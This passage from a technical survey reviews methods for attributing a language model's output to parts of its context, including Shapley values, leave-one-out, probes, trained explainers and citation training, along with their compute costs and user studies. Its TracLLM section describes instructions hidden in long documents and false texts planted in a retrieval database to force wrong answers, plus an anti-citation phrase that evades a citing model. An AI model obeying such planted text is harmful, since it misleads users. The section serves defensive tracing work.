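Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to credit no part of the context for a statement that comes from pre-training knowledge. They acknowledge that users may find a low score for a supporting source unintuitive, but they don't consider it an error. On this view, 0.1 nats is the correct attribution for a fact sheet that changed the log-probability by 0.1 nats. A user who wants to know whether the sheet supports the answer needs corroborative attribution.

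The second view fits these methods better. Trinh and colleagues themselves describe an attribution score as a property of the context and the model together, and fine-tuning changes the model. They also define a passage as necessary if the response becomes incorrect without it, and a model that has learned the fact doesn't need the passage in that sense. So it is hard to see why the ranking should stay the same after fine-tuning. But their practical warning still applies to anyone who discards evidence because it scored low.

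A low score also doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. The second model in the moon example may have read the figure off the sheet and would have used memory only if the sheet were missing. As with duplicate passages, removing the sheet shows only that the model could answer without it.

To meet the demand of Trinh and colleagues, a method would have to remove the learned fact as well as the passage. Suppose the two rows of the moon table describe one model before and after it learned the diameter. Compared with having neither source, the sheet alone adds 5.9 nats, the learned fact alone adds 5.8, and both together add 5.9. The Shapley values are then

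sheet: ½ × (5.9 + 0.1) = 3.0

learned fact: ½ × (5.8 + 0) = 2.9

This calculation needs a version of the model that never learned the fact. Trinh and colleagues had a close substitute in the original model, but outside such experiments, the calculation would require retraining the model or approximating the result.

The view of Cohen-Wang and colleagues requires much less. The analyst can keep the attribution and run the model once more without any passages to see how probable the response is given the question alone. The analyst can then corroborate the statement by separately checking whether the passage implies it. The fact sheet would pass this check, but the page about tides would not.

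Some uses need both kinds of attribution. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a lawyer with a generated legal document needs sources that confirm it follows local law and needs to know which documents it borrowed from. Wallat and colleagues say a faithful citation must both support the statement and have a causal effect on it. They suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or nothing.

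### Looking for the source inside the model

Since removal can't show which copy of a fact the model used, researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict the source from the model's hidden states. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) used prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, so the answer showed which source the model had followed. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that this mixes up where an answer comes from with how a model resolves a conflict between the two sources.

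The AttriWiki dataset is designed to leave the model only one source for each answer. For each name in a Wikipedia passage, the researchers first test whether the model can recall it without the passage. If it can, they delete the name from the passage, so the answer has to come from memory. If it can't, they leave the name in, so the answer has to come from the passage. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

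Probes distinguished the two cases with F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some, but not most, of the probes' success. A linear probe also correctly classified 92% to more than 99% of examples from two other question sets without retraining.

When both memory and the passage could supply the answer, the probe labeled 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. This is weak evidence that models often use a passage they don't need, because the probe could have learned to detect whether the passage contains the answer rather than whether the model used it. In the training examples, the answer appeared in the passage exactly when the model had to take it from there.

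Brink and colleagues tested this by placing the answer in an unrelated paragraph. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's to 0.54, close to chance. So the linear probe detects more than the presence of the answer, but it probably isn't accurate enough to tell which source the model used when both are available. The probes also work best on short factual answers, and each model needs its own probe.

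Even an accurate probe may detect a signal that the model doesn't use. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims, presented either as certain ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumor. They found a direction in the hidden states that encodes this difference in authority. Swapping the values along this direction between the two prompts reproduced 30% to 68% of the difference in how often the models followed the context. A direction learned from questions about states also identified authority almost perfectly in questions about countries, but editing it there at any single layer barely affected whether the model followed the context or its memory.

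It may also be wrong to expect a single source. Li, Chen and Tong (*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, 2025) report that highly influential attention heads contribute to both memory and context at once. Brink and colleagues, by contrast, cite *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* as evidence that memory and context mostly use separate circuits.

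In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a model could have remembered a passage at all. They compared the model's hidden states with and without the passage to predict whether it had been in the training data. Across nine models, their method ranked a seen passage above an unseen one 71% to 95% of the time, compared with at most 60% for methods based on the text's likelihood. They state that this doesn't establish which source a given answer came from.

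Their labels are doubtful too. The "unseen" passages came from Wikipedia after February 2018, but the models came out in 2024 and had probably been trained on much later versions of Wikipedia. The classifier may have been detecting a passage's age or how often the model had seen it.

A simpler approach is to ask the model. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to name any information in the prompt without which they would have answered differently. This is hard when the answer agrees with the information, since the model might have given the same answer anyway. On one set of such answers from Qwen3-8B, the trained statements scored 0.77 at identifying which answers depended on the information. Asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer, and treating a "no" as a sign of dependence, scored 0.73. Both methods predict whether removing the information would change the answer,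 so neither can show which source the model used when it had two.

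## How much computing does attribution take, and how is it reduced?

The number of model runs needed to explain a fixed response to a 50-token prompt, with each token as a part, depends almost entirely on the method.

| Method | Runs for 50 tokens | Runs for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | the same |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes | the same |
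| Surrogate model, as in ContextCite | 32 to 256 | slightly more |
| Leave-one-out | 50, plus 1 for the full prompt | 100, plus 1 |
| Shapley values from 50 random orders | 2,550 | 5,050 |
| Trying every token in a vocabulary of 128,256 | 6.4 million | 12.8 million |
| Exact Shapley values | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ |

At a thousand runs per second, leave-one-out would take a twentieth of a second, trying every token nearly two hours, and exact Shapley values about 36,000 years.

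A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so 50 steps of Integrated Gradients, each with one forward and one backward pass, take about as much computing as 150 forward passes. Leave-one-out therefore takes less computing for this prompt, but Integrated Gradients takes less once a prompt has more than about 150 parts.

### Longer responses and longer prompts

These counts assume rescoring, which takes one pass per ablation however long the response is. Writing a new response takes one pass per token. Storing earlier results can keep these passes small, but they still have to run one after another. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* estimates that when the prompt contains an image, including an answer of 5 to 50 tokens lengthens a rescoring run by at most a few percent. Regenerating the same answer would take 5 to 50 passes. Naudot and colleagues point out that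 regeneration takes even more computing with reasoning models, since every new response includes new reasoning.

The cost of leave-one-out grows faster than the prompt does. Twice as many passages need twice as many runs, and each run is about twice as long. Liu and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

operations = 2 × P × T × n × (n − 1)

where P is the number of parameters in the model, n is the number of passages and T is the number of tokens in each. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 40 sentences of 30 tokens, this comes to 6.6 × 10¹⁵. For 80 sentences it is four times as much. The formula also leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the square of the length, so it underestimates the cost of very long prompts.

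### Trying every token

Computing the probabilistic attribution score of Shilpika and colleagues requires trying every token in the vocabulary at every position of the prompt. The published computations took hours of A100 GPU time, although the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters and the prompts were short. The time rises with vocabulary size, so a 50-token prompt takes about 2.5 million runs with GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens, and about 13 million with Gemma 3, which has about 262,000.

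Making the results repeatable takes some of the computing time. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which shifts the log-probabilities slightly. Shilpika and colleagues used settings that prevent this, and say the calculation would be faster without them.

They expect to save computation by summing over only the most probable replacements, but they haven't measured how much. Keeping 100 candidates per position would reduce the 6.4 million runs to 5,000. The candidates are hard to choose because one pass gives each one's probability based only on the text to its left, while the weights in the score also depend on the text to its right. In the soup example, "not" was the most likely word after "The soup was", but it had the lowest weight. An analyst who kept only "not" and "too" would get a score of 0.14 nats for "too", instead of the 0.40 given by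 the full calculation. A shortlist of 100 would usually cause a much smaller error, but choosing it with a model that reads the text on both sides of the gap would be safer.

### Shortcuts for leave-one-out

Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT, which combines several ways to approximate leave-one-out. They tested it on questions about supplied documents, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. The speedups marked "in theory" are calculated from their formulas for a context of 40 sentences, grouped into paragraphs of four.

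| Shortcut | Speedup | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse cached computation | 1.6× measured, 2× in theory | almost no loss |
| Score paragraphs, then the sentences of the best two | 3.8× in theory | paragraph scores correlate at 0.97 with summed sentence scores |
| Use an 8-billion-parameter model instead | 9× in theory | scores correlate at 0.94 |
| Use a 1-billion-parameter model instead | 70× in theory | scores correlate at 0.88 |
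| Pick ten sentences with the 8-billion model, then score them with the 70-billion one | 5.8× in theory | keeps 85% of the key sentences |

Caching works because a transformer's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the analyst deletes the thirtieth sentence, the results for the first 29 don't change and can be reused. Caching therefore saves almost nothing when the first sentence is deleted, nearly a full run when the last is deleted, and about half a run on average. It changes the scores very slightly because of rounding.

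The same trick hardly helps ContextCite, which removes about half of the sentences at random. On average, only one sentence comes before the first removed sentence, so there is little to reuse.

Scoring paragraphs first, as MExGen does, reduces the number of model runs, but the speedup for a long document can't exceed the number of sentences per paragraph unless the analyst adds more levels. This approach can also discard a fact that appears in two paragraphs, because removing either paragraph alone has little effect. If the method drops one copy and keeps the other, the later scores change greatly. In the three-passage example, B has a leave-one-out score of 0 nats while A is present and 6 nats once A is gone. The score of 6 may well be more useful than 0, but it no longer approximates leave-one-out on the full prompt.

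A smaller model can stand in for a larger one because it only has to rescore a response the larger model has already written. The correlations in the table are high, but they come from models in the same family, which share much of their design and training data. When Liu and colleagues used Mistral 7B as a stand-in for Llama 70B, accuracy fell somewhat.

A more specific risk is that the small model knows less. If the large model has learned the moon's diameter and the small one hasn't, the fact sheet may get 0.1 nats from the large model and 5.9 from the small one. A correlation over many sentences can be high even if such cases go wrong. Pruning reduces the risk, since the large model gives the final scores, but it can't recover a key sentence that the small model threw away. (Liu and colleagues define a key sentence as one whose exact leave-one-out score is an outlier by a statistical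 test.)

The shortcuts save on different things, so their speedups roughly multiply. Liu and colleagues report combined speedups of more than 300 times, which made attribution 30 times faster than generating the response. Even at that speed, AttriBoT came closer to the large model's exact leave-one-out ranking than gradients, attention or text similarity did. Its agreement with sentences people had marked as important was only 10% lower than exact leave-one-out's. The results were similar with Qwen 2.5 72B, except that averaged attention weights did unexpectedly well.

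AttriBoT also matched ContextCite's accuracy with a small fraction of the computing. However, accuracy in this test meant agreement with leave-one-out rankings, while ContextCite estimates what a sentence adds when about half of the others are missing. The comparison shows that AttriBoT takes much less computing to get leave-one-out scores, which is an advantage only if the analyst wants those scores.

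### Getting more from each Shapley run

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) ranks passages in order to discard the less useful ones. It estimates Shapley values from 50 random orders of about ten passages, which takes around 500 evaluations. An exact calculation for ten passages would need 1,024, and the saving grows quickly with the number of passages. The method evaluates a trained approximation of the value function, so its error bound includes both the approximation error and the sampling error, and sampling more orders reduces only the sampling error.

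An analyst can also reduce the error without adding runs. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many estimators, including KernelSHAP, have the same main source of error. It depends on how often the method draws each subset of parts and on how well some surrogate, which may be only implicit, predicts the value function. An estimator that makes both explicit is

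φ(i) ≈ φ(i, h) + average of [ρ(S) / q(S)] × [v(S) − h(S)]

Here h is a surrogate whose Shapley values φ(i, h) are easy to calculate, and q(S) is the probability of drawing subset S. The factor ρ(S) is the weight of v(S) in the Shapley formula, and it is positive if S contains part i and negative otherwise. The surrogate provides most of the estimate, and the sampled runs are used only to correct its errors.

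For passage A in the three-passage example, an estimate from one subset drawn with equal probability has a standard deviation of 9.4 nats if h is always zero. If h is the linear surrogate that gave A 2.5 nats, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 nats. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the same accuracy takes about a fourteenth as many runs with the surrogate. Drawing subsets with large weighted mistakes more often reduces the standard deviation further, to 2.3 nats. The gain would be smaller in practice, because this surrogate was fitted to all eight subsets and a real one has to be fitted to the sample.

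The EASE method uses 20% of its runs as a pilot sample to decide how often to draw subsets of each size. It then fits the surrogate to one half of the remaining runs, corrects it with the other half, and repeats this with the halves swapped, so that no run corrects a surrogate it helped to fit.

EASE had the lowest error at most budgets on six real datasets. It was used to value training data from different US states in two tests, to explain an image classifier in one, and to explain random forests, which are collections of decision trees, in three. Its advantage was clear in the first three tests and small on the random forests, where a simple surrogate seemed to predict most of the variation. None of the tests used a language model. EASE might help when a prompt repeats facts, which causes large errors in a linear surrogate, but this is untested.

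Running the model took most of the time in the three tests that Liu, Lee and colleagues timed, so the extra calculations added little time. But the most runs used was 200 per part, which would mean 10,000 runs for the 50-token prompt. Better estimators will probably make Shapley values practical for one or two dozen passages sooner than for individual tokens.

### Training a network to give the answer

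All of these estimators start again with each prompt. A trained explainer instead does most of the work once, as AT2 does when it learns which attention heads to trust. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* introduced Seq2SHAP for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It works as follows:

1. For each training question, run the model on 512 random subsets of the question's tokens and the image's regions, and stop the model from attending to the rest.
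2. Estimate Shapley values from these runs by regression, as KernelSHAP does.
3. Train a small network to reproduce the values from the model's hidden states in its middle layer.
4. For a new question, run the model once with the image and once without it, and run the network once. Shift the outputs so that they add up to the right total.

The paper compares this with KernelSHAP on Qwen3-VL-8B. The reference is KernelSHAP with 1,500 subsets, and the correlations are for two sets of questions.

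| Method | Model runs | Seconds per question | Correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 subsets | 1,500 | 23.37 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 200 | 3.30 | 0.994 and 0.996 |
| Seq2SHAP | 2 | 0.13 | 0.989 and 0.991 |

The paper reports a 187-fold speedup. The fairer comparison is with using 200 subsets, which is slightly more accurate than Seq2SHAP and takes about 26 times as long. The correlations are weak evidence that each token's attribution is right, because they cover only one summary score per question and training rewarded the network for matching that score.

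Training the explainer network on about 9,800 questions took about five million model runs. Including training, the network uses fewer runs than a method that needs 1,500 subsets per question after about 3,300 new questions, or after about 25,000 if the method needs only 200 subsets. Another model would need its own explainer, and all the tests used questions with two possible answers.

The paper also checks three of the four Shapley axioms on 32 questions with 802 parts. Seq2SHAP's attributions add up to the right total almost exactly, but the final shift guarantees that. KernelSHAP's attributions missed the total by 11% on average, apparently because the researchers compared their sum with a rerun of the model that gave slightly different values.

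The other checks are more informative. Parts that almost never changed the model's answer got small attributions from both methods, averaging 0.20 standard deviations with Seq2SHAP and 0.17 with KernelSHAP, though only five parts met the strictest definition. For pairs of parts with nearly equal effects, the attributions differed by 0.19 standard deviations with Seq2SHAP and 0.41 with KernelSHAP. Seq2SHAP's trained network may do better here because it averages out some of the sampling noise. Linearity was not tested.

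### Do the models look at the image?

The summary score is meant to show when a model answers from language alone. For example, a model may say "yellow" when asked the color of a banana that is visibly not yellow. The target score measures how far a set of parts moves the model's answer toward the one it gives without the image. The summary score is high when the question's words move the answer toward that text-only answer and the image doesn't move it away.

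The main test used 842 statements about images that contradict common sense, and nine models judged each statement true or false. Of the tenth of judgments with the lowest scores, 96% were correct, compared with 15% of the tenth with the highest scores. The rank correlation between score and correctness was −0.57 overall and ranged from −0.17 to −0.73 for individual models.

This is good evidence that the models often follow common sense when the image contradicts it, but it doesn't show what share of answers come from language alone. The correlation is also stronger because of the test images. The text-only answer is usually wrong on them, so a score for closeness to that answer will be high for many errors. Checking whether the answer changes when the image is missing might catch many of the same errors. On two sets of questions about ordinary photographs, the chance that a wrong answer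 from Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher than a right one was only 63% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adding the score to the training objective raised accuracy on the common-sense test by an average of 4.5 percentage points over the same training without it, and seven of eight models improved. The score treats the whole question and the whole image as the only two parts, so exact Shapley values take four runs and Seq2SHAP wasn't needed.

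Speed mattered more in a search for better prompts. For each of 374 statements that Qwen3-VL-8B had misjudged, the researchers scored 38 candidate instructions to put before the statement and kept the one with the lowest score. At the measured speeds, this scoring takes about half an hour with Seq2SHAP and 92 hours with the 1,500-subset reference. The search corrected 113 of the errors, compared with 7 for a fixed instruction. It started only from wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how many right answers the same search would make wrong.

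### When the provider returns only text

Many of these reductions depend on access to the model. Gradients, attention weights and Seq2SHAP require its internal values, and rescoring requires its probabilities. An analyst who gets only text has to regenerate the response for each ablation and compare the results, as Naudot and colleagues did through OpenAI's interface. For the 50-token prompt, leave-one-out would take 51 responses, and their sliding window of three tokens would take up to 384. Exact Shapley values would take far too many, so dividing the prompt into sentences or passages is more practical than using tokens.

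Sampling takes more computing, since averaging ten responses for each ablation would increase the number of responses from 51 to 510. Greedy decoding removes most of the variation, but it can hide an effect, because a passage may make an answer much less likely without changing which answer is most likely.

For short answers, the analyst can estimate the probability of an answer by counting how often the model gives it. If a model answers "yes" in 50 of 100 runs, the estimate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a passage that moves the probability from 50% to 90%, but not one that moves it to 53%. Counting doesn't work for long responses because the exact wording may never appear again.

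An analyst can use less computing by rescoring the provider's response with an open model, as AttriBoT does with its stand-in models. This requires only the text of the prompt and response. The attributions then describe the open model. The evidence that they also apply to the original model is strongest when both models belong to the same family, and a commercial provider may not offer an open model from the same family. The analyst can check the result with a few calls to the original model, by deleting the highest-ranked passages and seeing whether its answer changes more than when other passages of similar length are deleted.

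## Do attributions help the people who use them?

People use attributions for tasks such as fixing a prompt or finding the document behind a mistake. An attribution can be correct by its own definition and still not help if the person needed to know something else. A theorem shows how large this mismatch can be for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

### A total doesn't reveal a slope

Suppose a model takes a single number as input. The real input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the model's output at 1 is 1. Here are four models that fit this description, each of which continues past 1 at the slope it had just before 1.

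| Output as the input goes from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point, then stays flat | 1 | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 2 by the halfway point, then falls to 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 by the halfway point, then rises to 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Each model has only one input, so a complete method must attribute to it the whole difference between the outputs at 1 and at 0. The input therefore gets the same attribution in the first three models, although increasing it slightly would raise the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's. In the fourth model, the input gets an attribution of zero, although near 1 this model behaves exactly like the first.

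*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution its own function would get. This property extends the example to models with many inputs.

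Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls with an input near its real value, and decides by some rule that looks only at the attributions. Sensitivity is the share of falling models that the rule detects, and specificity is the share of rising models that it correctly clears, both in the worst case. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does equally well, with 50% for each. The same limit holds for any other pair of local behaviors, such as changing and staying flat. The theorem requires a class of models that includes bent lines like those in the table, which neural networks can produce. It also requires the baseline to reach outside the range of inputs the question is about.

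Real networks may behave better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks, none of which generated text, on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

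### Which questions about text are affected

The theorem matters when someone wants to edit a prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for "about 100 words", and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives "100" a lot of credit for the response. The user can't infer from this what "120" would do, because the method compared "100" with the zeros. The formal proof covers inputs that vary continuously, as embeddings do. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A position in a prompt meets that condition because it could hold any token in the vocabulary.

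When a passage is either present or absent, there are no intermediate values at which the model could behave unexpectedly. To find out what happens without the passage, the analyst can delete it and rescore the response. This gives the leave-one-out attribution, which isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A Shapley value would still be the wrong number to use here, because it can differ from the effect of deletion. Passage A in the three-passage example has a Shapley value of 7/3 nats, but deleting it doesn't change the response's score.

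Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations when the inputs are continuous. In one of their examples, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark. Many questions about prompts take far fewer. You can measure how probable the original response is without a passage by running the model once. If the decoding is greedy, you can see what the model writes when "100" becomes "120" by generating one new response.

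### Checking and improving answers

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite's attributions could help a language model check its own answers. Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and ContextCite identified the parts of the context that had most influenced each answer. The same model, given only those parts, then judged whether the answer was correct. It distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones substantially better than when it was given the whole context.

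The check flags a statement as suspect if the text that led to it doesn't support it. A true statement based on knowledge stored in the model's weights may fail, because the context may contain no such text. And a model that misread a sentence may misread it again during the check.

When the model answered again from only the top-ranked parts, its answers improved on both datasets, with 2 to 16 parts kept on HotpotQA and 8 to 128 on Natural Questions. This improvement wasn't obvious in advance, because the attributions explain the first answer, and if that answer was wrong, the top-ranked parts may include the text that caused the error.

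Both gains are relative to the full context, so they show that a shorter and more relevant context helps. But a search for text related to the question might find such a context without 32 or more extra runs of the model. AT2's learned scores improved HotpotQA answers more than averaged attention did, which is some evidence that the choice of method matters. No person used the attributions in any of these tests, so the improvements are in the system's output.

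### Finding the text behind a bad answer

Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because a joke comment from Reddit was in the context. A developer who already knows that an answer is wrong may have to find such a comment among hundreds of passages. ContextCite reliably found the planted instructions in the earlier tests. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied a harder version of the task, with longer contexts and several planted texts.

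The full version of TracLLM also runs its splitting search with a third score, a Shapley value that averages only the largest fifth of a piece's contributions. This keeps cases where the piece adds little from lowering its score.

In one test, Wang and colleagues picked five random places in documents averaging 11,000 words and hid an instruction there to give a certain wrong answer. They cut the documents into 100-word passages. In another test, they added five false texts to a search database, and the model answered from the 50 passages that the search returned. Each attribution method selected five passages. The table gives the share of the selected passages that were planted, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model.

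| Method | Hidden instructions | Seconds | False texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Each passage as the only context | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |

Leave-one-out does badly because removing one copy leaves four others in place. Running the model on each passage alone (second row) does surprisingly well. It is about as accurate as TracLLM and takes around 1% of the time, since each run reads only one passage.

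Testing passages one at a time works less well when fewer texts are planted. With a single planted text, it found 84% of the hidden instructions and 78% of the false texts, compared with 93% and 92% for TracLLM. It also misses most planted texts when two work only together. Wang and colleagues planted one sentence giving Bob's favorite phrase and another telling the model to answer with that phrase. Testing passages one at a time found 14% of these texts and TracLLM found 95%, though TracLLM also named many passages that were not planted.

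The strongest evidence of practical value comes from removing the passages TracLLM identified. With three hidden instructions, Llama gave the attacker's answer 77% of the time, and removing five passages reduced this to 3%. With three false texts, the rate fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% seen without any attack.

A sensible routine would be to test each passage alone, delete the suspect passages and run the model again. If the wrong answer persists, TracLLM is worth the several minutes it takes to run.

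Asking a stronger model for citations can also work, but an attacker can interfere with it. In a test with false texts planted for HotpotQA questions, 88% of the passages GPT-4o cited were planted ones, better than TracLLM's 80%. When Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to each false text, GPT-4o's figure fell to 55%.

### Training a model to cite by ablation

Citations are the form of attribution that most users see. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used ablations to train a model to write better ones. For each statement in a response, the model proposes several sets of sentences to cite, and each set earns

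reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | all the other sentences)

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context is not. If the response in the three-passage example counts as one statement, citing only A gives a reward of 4 − 6 = −2 nats, because A alone contributes 4 and B and C together contribute 6. Citing A and C gives 6 − 4 = 2, and citing all three gives 6. The reward therefore handles duplicates, on which leave-one-out fails, but it does so by favoring citations of every copy.

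It also tends to favor long citations. A model trained directly on the highest-scoring citations learned to cite more text, and its citation score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by padding the rejected citation in each training pair with random nearby sentences until the lengths matched, and the score rose to 71.5.

Across five datasets, training raised the average citation score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 73.8 to 77.9. The score rose to 79.1 when the trained model also sampled ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward. The answers were about as accurate as before. ContextCite scored 68.9 with 256 ablations, though with a different model.

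GPT-4o produced these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The test is therefore corroborative, although the training signal is contributive, so ContextCite's lower score doesn't mean it was worse at finding what the model relied on. Support is the more useful measure for a reader checking a claim, but the evaluation involved no readers, so it doesn't show whether better citations help them catch more errors.

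### Studies with people

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sought the views of the intended users of their method, FeatureSHAP. The method divides a prompt into pieces that are meaningful to a programmer, such as one requirement or one statement of code, and scores them from regenerated outputs, much as TokenSHAP scores tokens.

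They first checked whether the method gives little credit to irrelevant added text, such as a sentence about zebras in caves. The added sentence got between 1% and 5% of the credit on average, compared with 16% to 19% for random scores. But they kept only the cases in which the addition left the output unchanged. In all of those cases, leave-one-out would give the sentence exactly zero credit with one extra run. In a harder test with pieces from other prompts, GPT-5-mini did nearly as well as the method by guessing which pieces mattered.

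In the survey, 37 people from the researchers' academic network each looked at six highlighted examples. Nearly half were doctoral students, and 19% worked in industry. They rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether the highlights marked the most important parts and whether they would help in accepting, changing or rejecting the output. The median ratings were 4 for both writing code and summarizing it.

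Vitale and colleagues conclude that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners make more informed decisions. However, their survey didn't measure decisions, and it had no comparison group, so highlights from another method might have been rated as highly. The participants also couldn't see what the model had relied on, so their agreement with the highlights shows plausibility, not faithfulness. One participant described how the highlights could do harm: "I might mistakenly accept generated code" that handles the highlighted requirements well and ignores the others.

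In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' study of news summaries, participants preferred the BERTScore highlights, but the deletion tests didn't support that preference. This shows why preference is a poor measure of usefulness.

Yin and Neubig came closest to measuring a benefit, because they asked students to guess GPT-2's predictions and could score each guess as right or wrong. Even the best explanation raised the students' accuracy by only about four percentage points, and predicting a model's next word is quite different from deciding whether to trust the model.

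A more direct study would give developers a model's wrong answers, whose causes the researchers already know, and measure how long the developers take to find each cause. One group would get attributions, while a baseline group would get only a button that deletes a passage and runs the model again.
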